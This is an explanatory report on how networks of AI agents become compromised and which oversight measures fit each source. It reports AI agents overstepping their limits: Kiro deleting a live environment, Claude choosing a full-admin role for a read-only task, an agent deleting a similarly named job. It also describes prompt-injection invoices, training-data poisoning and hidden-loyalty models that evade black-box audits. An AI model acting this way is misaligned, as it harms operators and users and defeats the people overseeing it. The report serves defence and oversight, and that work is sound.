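# Sources of compromise in interconnected AI systems and the oversight measures each requires

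## Networked AI systems and four sources of compromise

A network of AI systems consists of two or more systems whose outputs can affect one another. One system may send another a message, leave it a file, vote with it on a decision or hand it a task. A system is compromised when it no longer serves the purposes its operators authorised, whatever the cause. A compromise can begin in four ways: a person with the right to act on the system makes an honest mistake, somebody alters the system on purpose, an outsider feeds it material that makes it misbehave, or a problem spreads from a connected system that is already compromised. The damage may look the same in all four cases, but the safeguards differ. For example, a filter that searches incoming email for hostile text won't detect that a clerk has typed the wrong account number.

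### Agents and the links between them

Most of the systems discussed here are agents. An agent is an AI model, currently usually a large language model, inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The software turns the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or calling a payment service, and turns the results back into text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other programs. By that definition, a program that sends a model one question and prints the answer is not an agent, because it cannot respond to a failed attempt by trying something else. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, lists further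 parts of an agent: memory, outside data sources and, in some systems, the ability to create sub-agents for parts of a task.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It defines a network by whether agents interact, regardless of how many models they use. Two agents that run on the same model form a network if their outputs can affect each other, but a single agent that calls its model ten times does not.

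Agents can be linked in four ways: through messages, shared state, joint decisions and delegation. A message lets one agent influence another directly. Shared state, meaning memory, files or databases that several agents read and write, preserves that influence after the exchange ends, so it can still affect an agent that starts work a month later. A joint decision combines several outputs into one. Agreement can look like strong evidence even when the agents share a model or a source and err together, or when one of them has a Byzantine fault and sends each of the others different information. Delegation passes on authority and is where text turns into action, because the receiving agent may hold a password or a spending limit that the sender lacks.

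Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations connected agents by design. One exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Unplanned networks are easier to overlook. They form when assistants that work for different employees use the same documents, calendars or code.

### An invoice and four agents

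Suppose a firm pays its suppliers through four AI agents. The receiving agent watches a mailbox and saves the attachments. The reading agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The checking agent compares these with the purchase order and with the firm's supplier record, a database that all four can read. The paying agent sends the money and is the only one that holds the banking credentials.

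The system has all four kinds of link. The agents pass messages from one to the next and consult a shared record. The reading and checking agents make a joint decision on each invoice, which goes forward only if they agree on its details. Their approval prompts the paying agent to use its authority to pay. One day the firm pays a genuine invoice into an account that does not belong to the supplier.

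### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not automatically trust each other. The firm's mailbox is an obvious one because anybody can write to it, but a designer may well miss the one at the handover from the checking agent to the paying agent.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that the acceptance may be "only implicit, even unthinking". They consider system A to trust system B to the extent that A cannot tolerate B's failures. If the paying agent sends whatever the checking agent approves, it depends on the checking agent completely, whether or not any engineer chose this.

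Trust boundaries are harder to draw around agents because the model chooses its own sequence of actions. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, one user message leads an agent to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different trust boundary, and the model chooses which ones to cross based on text that an attacker may have written. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that most security frameworks still assume fixed control flow and bounded trust boundaries. They used a generative model to help compile their list of 193 threats, so their argument deserves more weight than the number of threats.

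### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers classified the causes of computer failure long before agents existed, and the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues still covers most cases. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. In the invoice case, a clerk's slip could be the fault, the wrong account number in the supplier record the error, and the misdirected payment the failure. The payment may come weeks after the slip, and if no invoice ever uses the wrong account number, no failure occurs.

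Their taxonomy classifies faults by eight criteria. In principle these yield 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. Two of the criteria carry over directly to networks of agents.

One way to classify faults is by the objective of the person responsible. A fault is malicious if that person meant to cause harm, and nonmalicious otherwise. Avižienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious faults into mistakes, which are unintended actions, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. An operator who skips a procedure without realising what may follow has made a bad decision. People can therefore intend an action without intending the harm it causes. A clerk who skips a confirmation call to meet a deadline, for example, means to skip the call but not to cause a wrong payment.

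The other criterion is whether a fault is inside the system's boundary (internal) or outside it (external). An external fault normally does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is itself an internal fault, so a successful attack normally involves both kinds. The taxonomy also describes how failures spread between systems. When system A fails while serving system B, A's failure is an external fault for B and can cause B to fail too.

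### Three questions that separate the sources

Three questions follow from these distinctions: whether someone intended the compromise, whether that person had legitimate access, and whether the fault began in this system or came from a connected one that was already compromised.

| Source | Intent to compromise | Legitimate access | Where the fault began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider error | No | Yes | This system |
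| Deliberate corruption | Yes | Often | This system |
| Adversarial attack | Yes | No | This system, at its inputs |
| Contamination | Either | Either | A connected system |

Insider error is an honest mistake by a person authorized to act on the system, or by an agent acting with that person's authority. For example, a clerk updating the supplier record pastes in another company's account number. In deliberate corruption, someone intentionally changes a system's instructions, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or components. For example, an administrator rewrites the checking agent's instructions so that it accepts any account for one supplier.

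In an adversarial attack, an outsider manipulates what a system reads without altering the system itself. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text in the material that the system will treat as an instruction. For example, a fraudster might email a firm an invoice with hidden text telling the agent that reads it to pay into a new account. Contamination is compromise that spreads from one system to another. For example, a supplier's corrupted billing agent might send a false account number through a channel that the firm's agents accept without question.

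Whether a compromise counts as contamination depends on the system under examination. The same compromise was contamination for the firm, because it came from the supplier, but deliberate corruption for the supplier. Every contamination traces back to a compromise that began in another way, so it is best to ask first where the problem originated.

Access is the least clear-cut of the three. A stranger can plant false examples in a public dataset even though they have no access to the model that later trains on it, while a thief with a stolen password has access but no right to it. Both cases belong with deliberate corruption because the system itself ends up altered. Avižienis and colleagues class an operator who exceeds their rights as an external intruder. By the same reasoning, an employee who is allowed to ask about invoices but words a question to trigger a payment is an outsider where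 payments are concerned.

Security practice often groups these sources differently. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers harm that insiders do with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so it puts careless clerks and corrupt administrators in the same category. CISA's revised guide keeps that breadth and adds material on AI, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). The category is too broad for choosing safeguards, though it makes sense for a department that manages staff. A confirmation screen may stop a tired clerk from making a mistake, but it won't stop a thief from confirming a theft.

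Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) was an early attempt to sort AI systems in a similar way. Its matrix crosses two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, environment, and independently (through changes a system makes to itself). The eight cells include sabotage during development by anyone with access, "a programmer, tester, even janitor", and poorly considered commands that users give after deployment. Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent design the most dangerous pathway because a designer can build every other kind of unsafe behaviour into the system.

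The matrix has no separate column for contamination. The "environment" column covers events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. A virus that infects an AI system falls under "on purpose", and the possibility that safe AIs may become dangerous as a group falls under "independently". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, nonetheless used the matrix as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy, partly because the matrix is simple.

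The four sources do not cover everything that can go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while trying to book a class for its user. No attacker was involved, and no one had made an obvious mistake.

### Source, symptom and position

A misdirected payment is a symptom and doesn't show which of the four sources caused it. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the labels researchers give to security failures in networks, such as "containment failure" or "confidentiality breach". These labels describe consequences, and the same consequence can have several causes.

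The main example is an attack in which hostile text from outside passes through normally functioning agents to one that has permission to run code or send email. Each step can look valid on its own because the input was allowed and the task came from a recognised agent. The violation can be detected only by tracing the request's origin and the authority behind it across the whole run.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice example. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, and other agents rely on its outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agent is what security specialists call a confused deputy, a trusted agent that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The audit logs look legitimate because the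 agent itself performed the actions.

An attacker's position is a separate matter again. Yang and colleagues distinguish four:

- An external adversary controls content or services outside the network, as the fraudster with the doctored invoice does.
- A user-level adversary works through an interface that the operators have authorised.
- A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents.
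- An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the store of shared state or the monitoring service.

The possible positions of an attacker overlap with the sources of compromise but do not match them one to one. The person in control of the supplier record might be a dishonest administrator or an intruder with a stolen password. A hostile member agent is a source of contamination for its neighbours, however the attacker gained control of it. The list of positions leaves out insider error because an error involves no adversary. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a similar limit. It sorts attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps once investigators know there was an attacker, but the firm does not know that on the morning after the wrong payment.

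The term "prompt injection" covers accidents as well as attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker supplies third-party material that the agent processes. It also describes an unintentional form, in which a badly worded request overrides the system's instructions. When an authorised user writes that request, it is an insider error, and a detector that looks for signs of malice is likely to miss it.

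### What oversight consists of

Oversight of a network depends on what people can see, who may intervene, and when. Reid and colleagues define it as visibility that lets the responsible humans interpret what agents do and step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation must deliberately assign people to the role and train them for it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which discusses the requirement of effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, defines a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor operations and intervene, and in a position to do so. An employee who clicks "approve" on every payment may meet neither condition, even if no payment can go through without that approval.

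The first limit is visibility, because a defence cannot reliably detect a failure outside its view, as Yang and colleagues point out. Someone who watches only the paying agent sees a valid approval and valid credentials, whichever of the four sources is involved. To tell the cases apart, they also need the original attachment, the history of the supplier record and the checking agent's instructions. A wider view creates its own risk, because it gathers sensitive data and control in one place, which then becomes worth attacking.

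One person rarely has all the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight involves halting or overriding single outputs, systemic oversight involves monitoring behaviour over many tasks and redesigning the system, and compliance oversight involves enforcing regulations and contracts. In the invoice firm, a finance clerk might hold a payment, but only an administrator can restore the checking agent's instructions, and neither can repair the supplier's billing agent.

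The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring tasks live with the ability to interrupt them, requiring human approval at decision points, and auditing afterwards with the means to reverse actions. Timing affects what each measure can prevent. Blocking a false message on arrival keeps the wrong account number out of the supplier record, so later payments don't use it. An audit a week later can still correct the record, but by then the firm has to ask its bank for the money back.

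## Insider error

Most insider errors stay small. A clerk who misreads one invoice causes one wrong payment, and the supplier soon complains. A mistake can grow into a network failure when the person or agent has more permissions than the task requires, nobody else reviews a change before it takes effect, or many systems share the faulty part.

### How a small mistake grows

An AI system's permissions limit how much damage an insider's mistake can do. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Such permissions may do no harm for months, until someone makes a mistake.

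*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes one such error. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation treated the live site as one of the duplicates that were safe to delete, and erased it along with a database of years of course data. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from his hosting provider. He later wrote that by letting the agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

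Mistakes also spread through shared state. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week. Amazon attributes one of them to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its own systems let the error have a "broader impact than it should have".

A fault in a shared component can affect every system that uses it. Engineers call such a fault a common cause when it makes supposedly independent components fail together. If the invoice firm's reading and checking agents run on the same model, a server fault that makes the model misread digits can lead both agents to accept the same wrong account number.

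Agents also make their own mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misjudges how much an action will affect, for example because it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. It distinguishes these honest mistakes from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

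Delegation makes these mistakes harder to spot. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's request would normally appear. Anthropic points out that the task therefore looks fully authorised to the second agent, even if the first misread what the user wanted.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Shortly before, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Amazon and several of its employees have given different accounts of what went wrong.

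The employees' account comes from the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. A senior employee described this outage and another involving a different Amazon tool as "small but entirely foreseeable".

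Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The company called the event extremely limited and said no customer had enquired about it. It also denies that a second event affected AWS.

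The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because the engineer's role made it possible to delete the environment and the agent chose to delete it. A narrower role would have prevented the outage, and a colleague who read the plan and objected might have prevented it too. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that is a reason to give the agent a narrower role than the engineer's. On either account this was an insider error, because the agent acted with an engineer's authority and nobody meant any harm.

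Management may have added to the risk. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. A target like that increases the number of changes agents make without increasing the number of people available to check them.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before any user's question. The new line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee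 after Grok blocks results*).

By that account, the employee meant to change the prompt but not to damage the product, so the case counts as insider error. This classification depends on Babuschkin's word, because the new line protected the company's owner, and an employee who wanted to censor the chatbot could have written the same text.

xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working, since the company publishes Grok's prompts. Publication did help with detection, but the line was already shaping answers by the time anyone saw it. One employee could alter what Grok told all its users, and in May 2025 another unauthorised change to its instructions got through.

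### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why its Claude models had given worse answers for several weeks. The company found three bugs that its own engineers had introduced or exposed during routine work.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with very long texts. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing unintentionally misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

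The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally made the models produce text that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.

The third bug affected how a model picks its next word. The model calculates a probability for each candidate and then samples from the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable candidate, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

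Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these missed the bugs:

- The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test could come out right even though a step on the way had gone wrong.
- Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the complaints therefore did not point to a single cause.
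- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faulty answers hard to find and reproduce.
- The company saw more complaints online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

### Least privilege

Measures against insider error all benefit from the fact that the person who made the mistake hides nothing. The engineer with the broad role had no reason to falsify a log, and the xAI employee left the new line where anybody could read it. Investigators can therefore generally trust logs, change histories and the accounts of the people involved, which would be unwise if one of those people had caused the damage on purpose.

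The first measure is least privilege, the rule that each person or agent holds only the permissions required for its current task. At the invoice firm, an administrator would set each agent's permissions separately. The receiving agent needs to save attachments but does not need access to the supplier record. The reading and checking agents need to read that record but not change it. The paying agent needs the banking credentials, but the bank can restrict it to accounts already on record and cap each payment.

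The agent should also have its own identity, with fewer permissions than the person who starts it. AWS lacked this, according to the Financial Times. The software should check permissions each time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check only at start-up, because permissions then stay in force after circumstances have changed.

In practice, people loosen the limits because they get in the way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. Agents can also request more access than they need. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only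 access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked the action.

Least privilege can't prevent mistakes in tasks a person is authorized to do. A clerk who maintains supplier records must be able to change account numbers, and can therefore enter a wrong one.

### Review before a change

A second person may catch a mistake that the first one missed. After the Kiro outage, AWS required peer review for access to production systems, the live ones that customers use. The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer. This matters because a colleague who doesn't know the system can approve a deletion as easily as the person who proposed it.

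Review works badly when people approve by habit. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code, though this is weak evidence of habit because most of the requests are probably harmless. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

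These numbers come from a company explaining why it wanted to replace manual approval with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at stake. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

It is better to ask reviewers less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans and commands differ in other ways, and some users may reject a plan only because they want a different design. But a plan does let a reviewer see the purpose of an action before the details. For example, a reviewer is more likely to notice and question "Delete and recreate the environment" as a line in a plan than as the fortieth command of an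 afternoon.

An automated check can handle routine requests, but it also makes errors. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Even careful reviewers can miss a fault that only appears under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent increasingly forgot why it was doing its work. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the change and the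 related code, and only the newer one found the bug.

### Staged release and the arithmetic of sampling

In a staged release, an organisation gives a change to a small group first, watches the results, and then extends it step by step. Engineers often call the first group a canary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends the same approach for agents in general, with incremental deployment that starts with low-risk tasks.

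The first stage reveals more when someone checks more outputs. If a fault affects a share p of outputs and someone checks n outputs at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault in 0.8% of outputs and 500 checks, this is 1 − 0.992^500, or about 98%. The table applies the formula to the shares that Anthropic reported for the routing error.

| Requests affected by the routing error | Share | Chance that 500 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
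|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, worst hour | 16% | Almost 100% | 18 |
| Sonnet 4, at first | 0.8% | 98% | 373 |
| Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 59% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI (upper limit) | 0.0004% | 0.2% | About 750,000 |

By this arithmetic, 500 checks in early August would almost certainly have included a misrouted request. Yet the bug went unexplained for weeks because the formula's assumptions did not hold.

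This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every faulty output. If the checker notices only half of them, the effective rate is 0.4% and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 87%. The larger problem is that models give some poor answers even when everything works. If 5% of answers are normally poor, 500 checks will turn up about 25 of them, give or take about 5 by chance. A fault in 0.8% of outputs adds only about 4, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation. The expected increase would reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only after around 3,000 checks. The stray Thai characters were much easier to test for, since a correct answer to an English question hardly ever contains them.

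The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If the 500 checks come from only ten conversations, and each conversation stays on one server, they amount to ten independent checks. The chance of catching the fault is then about 8%. Checkers should spread their sample over many users.

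Finally, the sample has to come from the live system. A test on a separate copy would not detect a routing error that exists only in production. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

Staging is also weak when two changes interact. The routing error affected few requests until a separate, apparently harmless change spread it. An organisation that watches each change only during its own release can miss such a combination, so checks need to continue after the release ends.

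In a network, the outputs of the first agents to be upgraded need limits too. If the invoice firm upgrades one agent as a trial and that agent writes to the supplier record, the other agents will read its mistakes even though they still run the old version. During the trial, the upgraded agent could write to a copy of the record instead, and a clerk could compare the copy with the real record.

### Automatic rollback

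Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. Engineers can automate it by keeping the old version ready and having the software switch back when a chosen measurement crosses a set threshold. This saves the time people would otherwise spend discussing whether there is a problem.

Anthropic deployed the misconfiguration that caused the stray characters on 25 August and rolled it back eight days later, on 2 September. It has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such characters are the clear signal an automatic rollback needs. A vague decline in quality is a poor trigger because a threshold sensitive enough to catch it would also keep undoing good changes.

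Rollback is useful partly because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the word-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the change back there as a precaution.

Rolling back a component does not undo what it has already done. Reverting the checking agent to last week's version doesn't recall a payment or correct the supplier record. Some actions cannot be reversed at all. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not put that person back. For such actions, prior approval and a separate backup matter more than a fast rollback.

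### Reporting without blame

Many mistakes are discovered only because someone reports them. If a clerk says "I pasted the wrong number on Tuesday", the firm can look up every payment to the affected supplier since then without an investigation. The clerk will say so only if admitting the mistake does them less harm than keeping quiet.

Amazon has long had a formal process for reviewing incidents, called Correction of Error. Teams review an incident together, whether or not it affected customers, and look for ways to stop a similar one from growing. xAI handled the Grok change differently. Nolan reported that Babuschkin publicly said the person responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He didn't name the person, but colleagues could probably work out who it was. The remark also drew attention away from the more useful question of why one employee could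 change the prompt alone.

Users are also part of the reporting system. In both of Anthropic's incidents, their complaints led the company to faults its own tests had missed. The first complaints in August 2025 looked like normal variation, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints are more useful when they include a time, an example and the software version, because engineers can then compare them with the list of recent changes.

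A report can be misleading even when the individuals behind it are honest. After Amazon's retail outages in March 2026, an internal document initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports this alongside the company's statement that only one incident involved AI tools. Amazon may have removed the phrase because it was wrong. But a company that sells AI tools has an interest in how people describe such failures, and engineers who rely on the final document would not learn that anyone had suspected a pattern.

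## Deliberate corruption by people with access

A malicious insider is a person who uses legitimate access to turn a system against the purposes its operators authorised. They will try to hide the change, unlike someone who has made a mistake.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with advanced models, rates insider attacks as moderately likely and lists foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as likely motives. The threat of prosecution deters some people, but an insider who acts already knows the systems and the gaps in their monitoring.

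Unlike someone who makes a mistake, an insider chooses where and when to corrupt the system. If an administrator at the invoice firm makes the checking agent accept any account number for a supplier that accounts for one in every 10,000 invoices, a random sample of 500 invoices has about a 5% chance of including any from that supplier. The administrator can also wait until the usual reviewer is on holiday.

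An insider may also attack the checks. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which Bowers and colleagues (2026) used only 32 doctored training examples to corrupt a classifier that screens another model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The classifier's overall performance fell so little that routine adversarial testing could miss the change.

### The Grok change of 14 May 2025

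At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, and another how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

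xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic (The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) carries the statement). The company already required a review of prompt changes, and it said that the change had got round this review. It restored the old prompt and announced new measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. xAI would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It would also have a team on duty at all hours to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

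The statement did not name the employee or explain the motive, how the review was bypassed, or what happened to the people involved. In July 2025, after Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts, members of both houses of Congress asked Musk in a U.S. Senate letter which of the promised checks xAI had put in place.

The May case fits deliberate corruption better than the February 2025 change to Grok's instructions, because the May employee got past a check, while the February employee made the change without asking anyone. We can still only guess at the intent. The employee may have believed that senior people wanted the change, or a senior person may have ordered it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim about South Africa. That is a reason to ask who knew of the change, but it doesn't show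 that Musk did.

### What each kind of access allows

Someone who can edit a system's instructions can change its behaviour for every user within minutes. The instructions are in plain language, so a change is easy to write, and easy to find if somebody compares the live text with the approved text. Restoring the approved text stops the change from affecting new answers.

Corrupting a model through its training takes longer and leaves less for reviewers to read. Developers first train a model on a vast body of mostly public text, then use smaller, mostly private sets of examples in post-training to shape how it answers. An insider can reach the private sets, study the filters that screen them and write examples that will pass. Training on these examples spreads the resulting tendency across billions of parameters, so reviewers have no suspicious line of code to notice. Banerjee and Aarne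 think companies may underestimate this risk because they expect attackers to come from outside.

An insider with access to the weights can replace the whole model. Crude damage is easy to spot because random changes make a model measurably worse than its saved copies, but a well-trained substitute may behave normally almost all the time. Operators can detect the swap with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if any part of the file does. They record the hash of the approved weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the running model's weights. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and so there is no approved hash.

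### Hidden loyalties

An insider could use this access to give a model a hidden loyalty. A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) warns that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs.

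Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to have a limited secret loyalty to one politician, using about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views contemplated violence or sabotage that would help the politician, and the model encouraged it. In others, the user's situation or the politician was different, and the model refused. In new conversations where both the situation and the politician matched, the trained models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. They did so at most 2.5% of the time when the situation was different, and at most 1% when the politician was.

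Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their outputs. They tried five techniques, such as asking directly about a loyalty or supplying the start of an incriminating answer. None worked unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of 30 attempts on one model, and untrained models produced no confirmed hits. An auditor who knew the name and kept trying would have had a fair chance of success. But when harmless conversations made up most of the training data, the rate fell to about 3% or less, even when the auditor knew the name.

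Checking the training data worked better. A separate model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of trouble. In the dataset with about 3% planted conversations, the model gave three conversations the highest rating, and one of them was planted. These numbers are tiny, but finding one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers could write examples that look innocent.

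Installing the loyalty also took the whole file, far more material than a simple backdoor needed. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and this one took fewer than 1,000 examples. An insider using this method would have to get a lot of text past whoever looks after the data without it being noticed. A broader loyalty, in which the model judges for itself how best to serve its principal, would be more dangerous. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce one.

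### Dividing the power to make a change

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. At the invoice firm, the administrator who writes the checking agent's instructions should not be able to deploy them, and the clerk who edits the supplier record should not be able to release payments.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each model release and each change to the training data or its filters. They add that someone independent should confirm that the released model is the one the approvers saw. Otherwise, an insider can get approval for one version and release another.

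Suppose one person in a hundred would knowingly approve a corrupt change. If two approvers decide independently, the chance that both would approve it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If the first can order the second to sign, the second signature adds no protection. Weaker influence also raises the chance. If the second approver follows the first in a share d of cases and decides independently in the rest, the chance is 0.01 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.01).

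| Arrangement | Chance that a corrupt change passes |
|---|---|
| One approver | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent approvers | 1 in 10,000 |
| The second follows the first in 10% of cases | About 1 in 900 |
| The second follows the first in half of cases | About 1 in 200 |
| The first can order the second | 1 in 100 |
| The insider picks any two approvers from a pool of 50 | About 1 in 11 |

The last row gives the chance that a pool of 50 contains at least two willing people, assuming the insider knows whom to ask. A firm can assign approvers at random and record refusals to prevent the insider from seeking out willing approvers.

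The calculation covers only willing accomplices, but an insider can also fool honest reviewers. About 86% of the professional testers in Anthropic's study let a planted dangerous command through. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it about 75% of the time. Requiring a second approver therefore protects well against dishonesty, which is rare, but poorly against inattention, which is common.

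Some approvers in a network may be agents, so an administrator who writes the instructions for both the reading agent and the checking agent controls both approvals.

### Logs that someone else keeps

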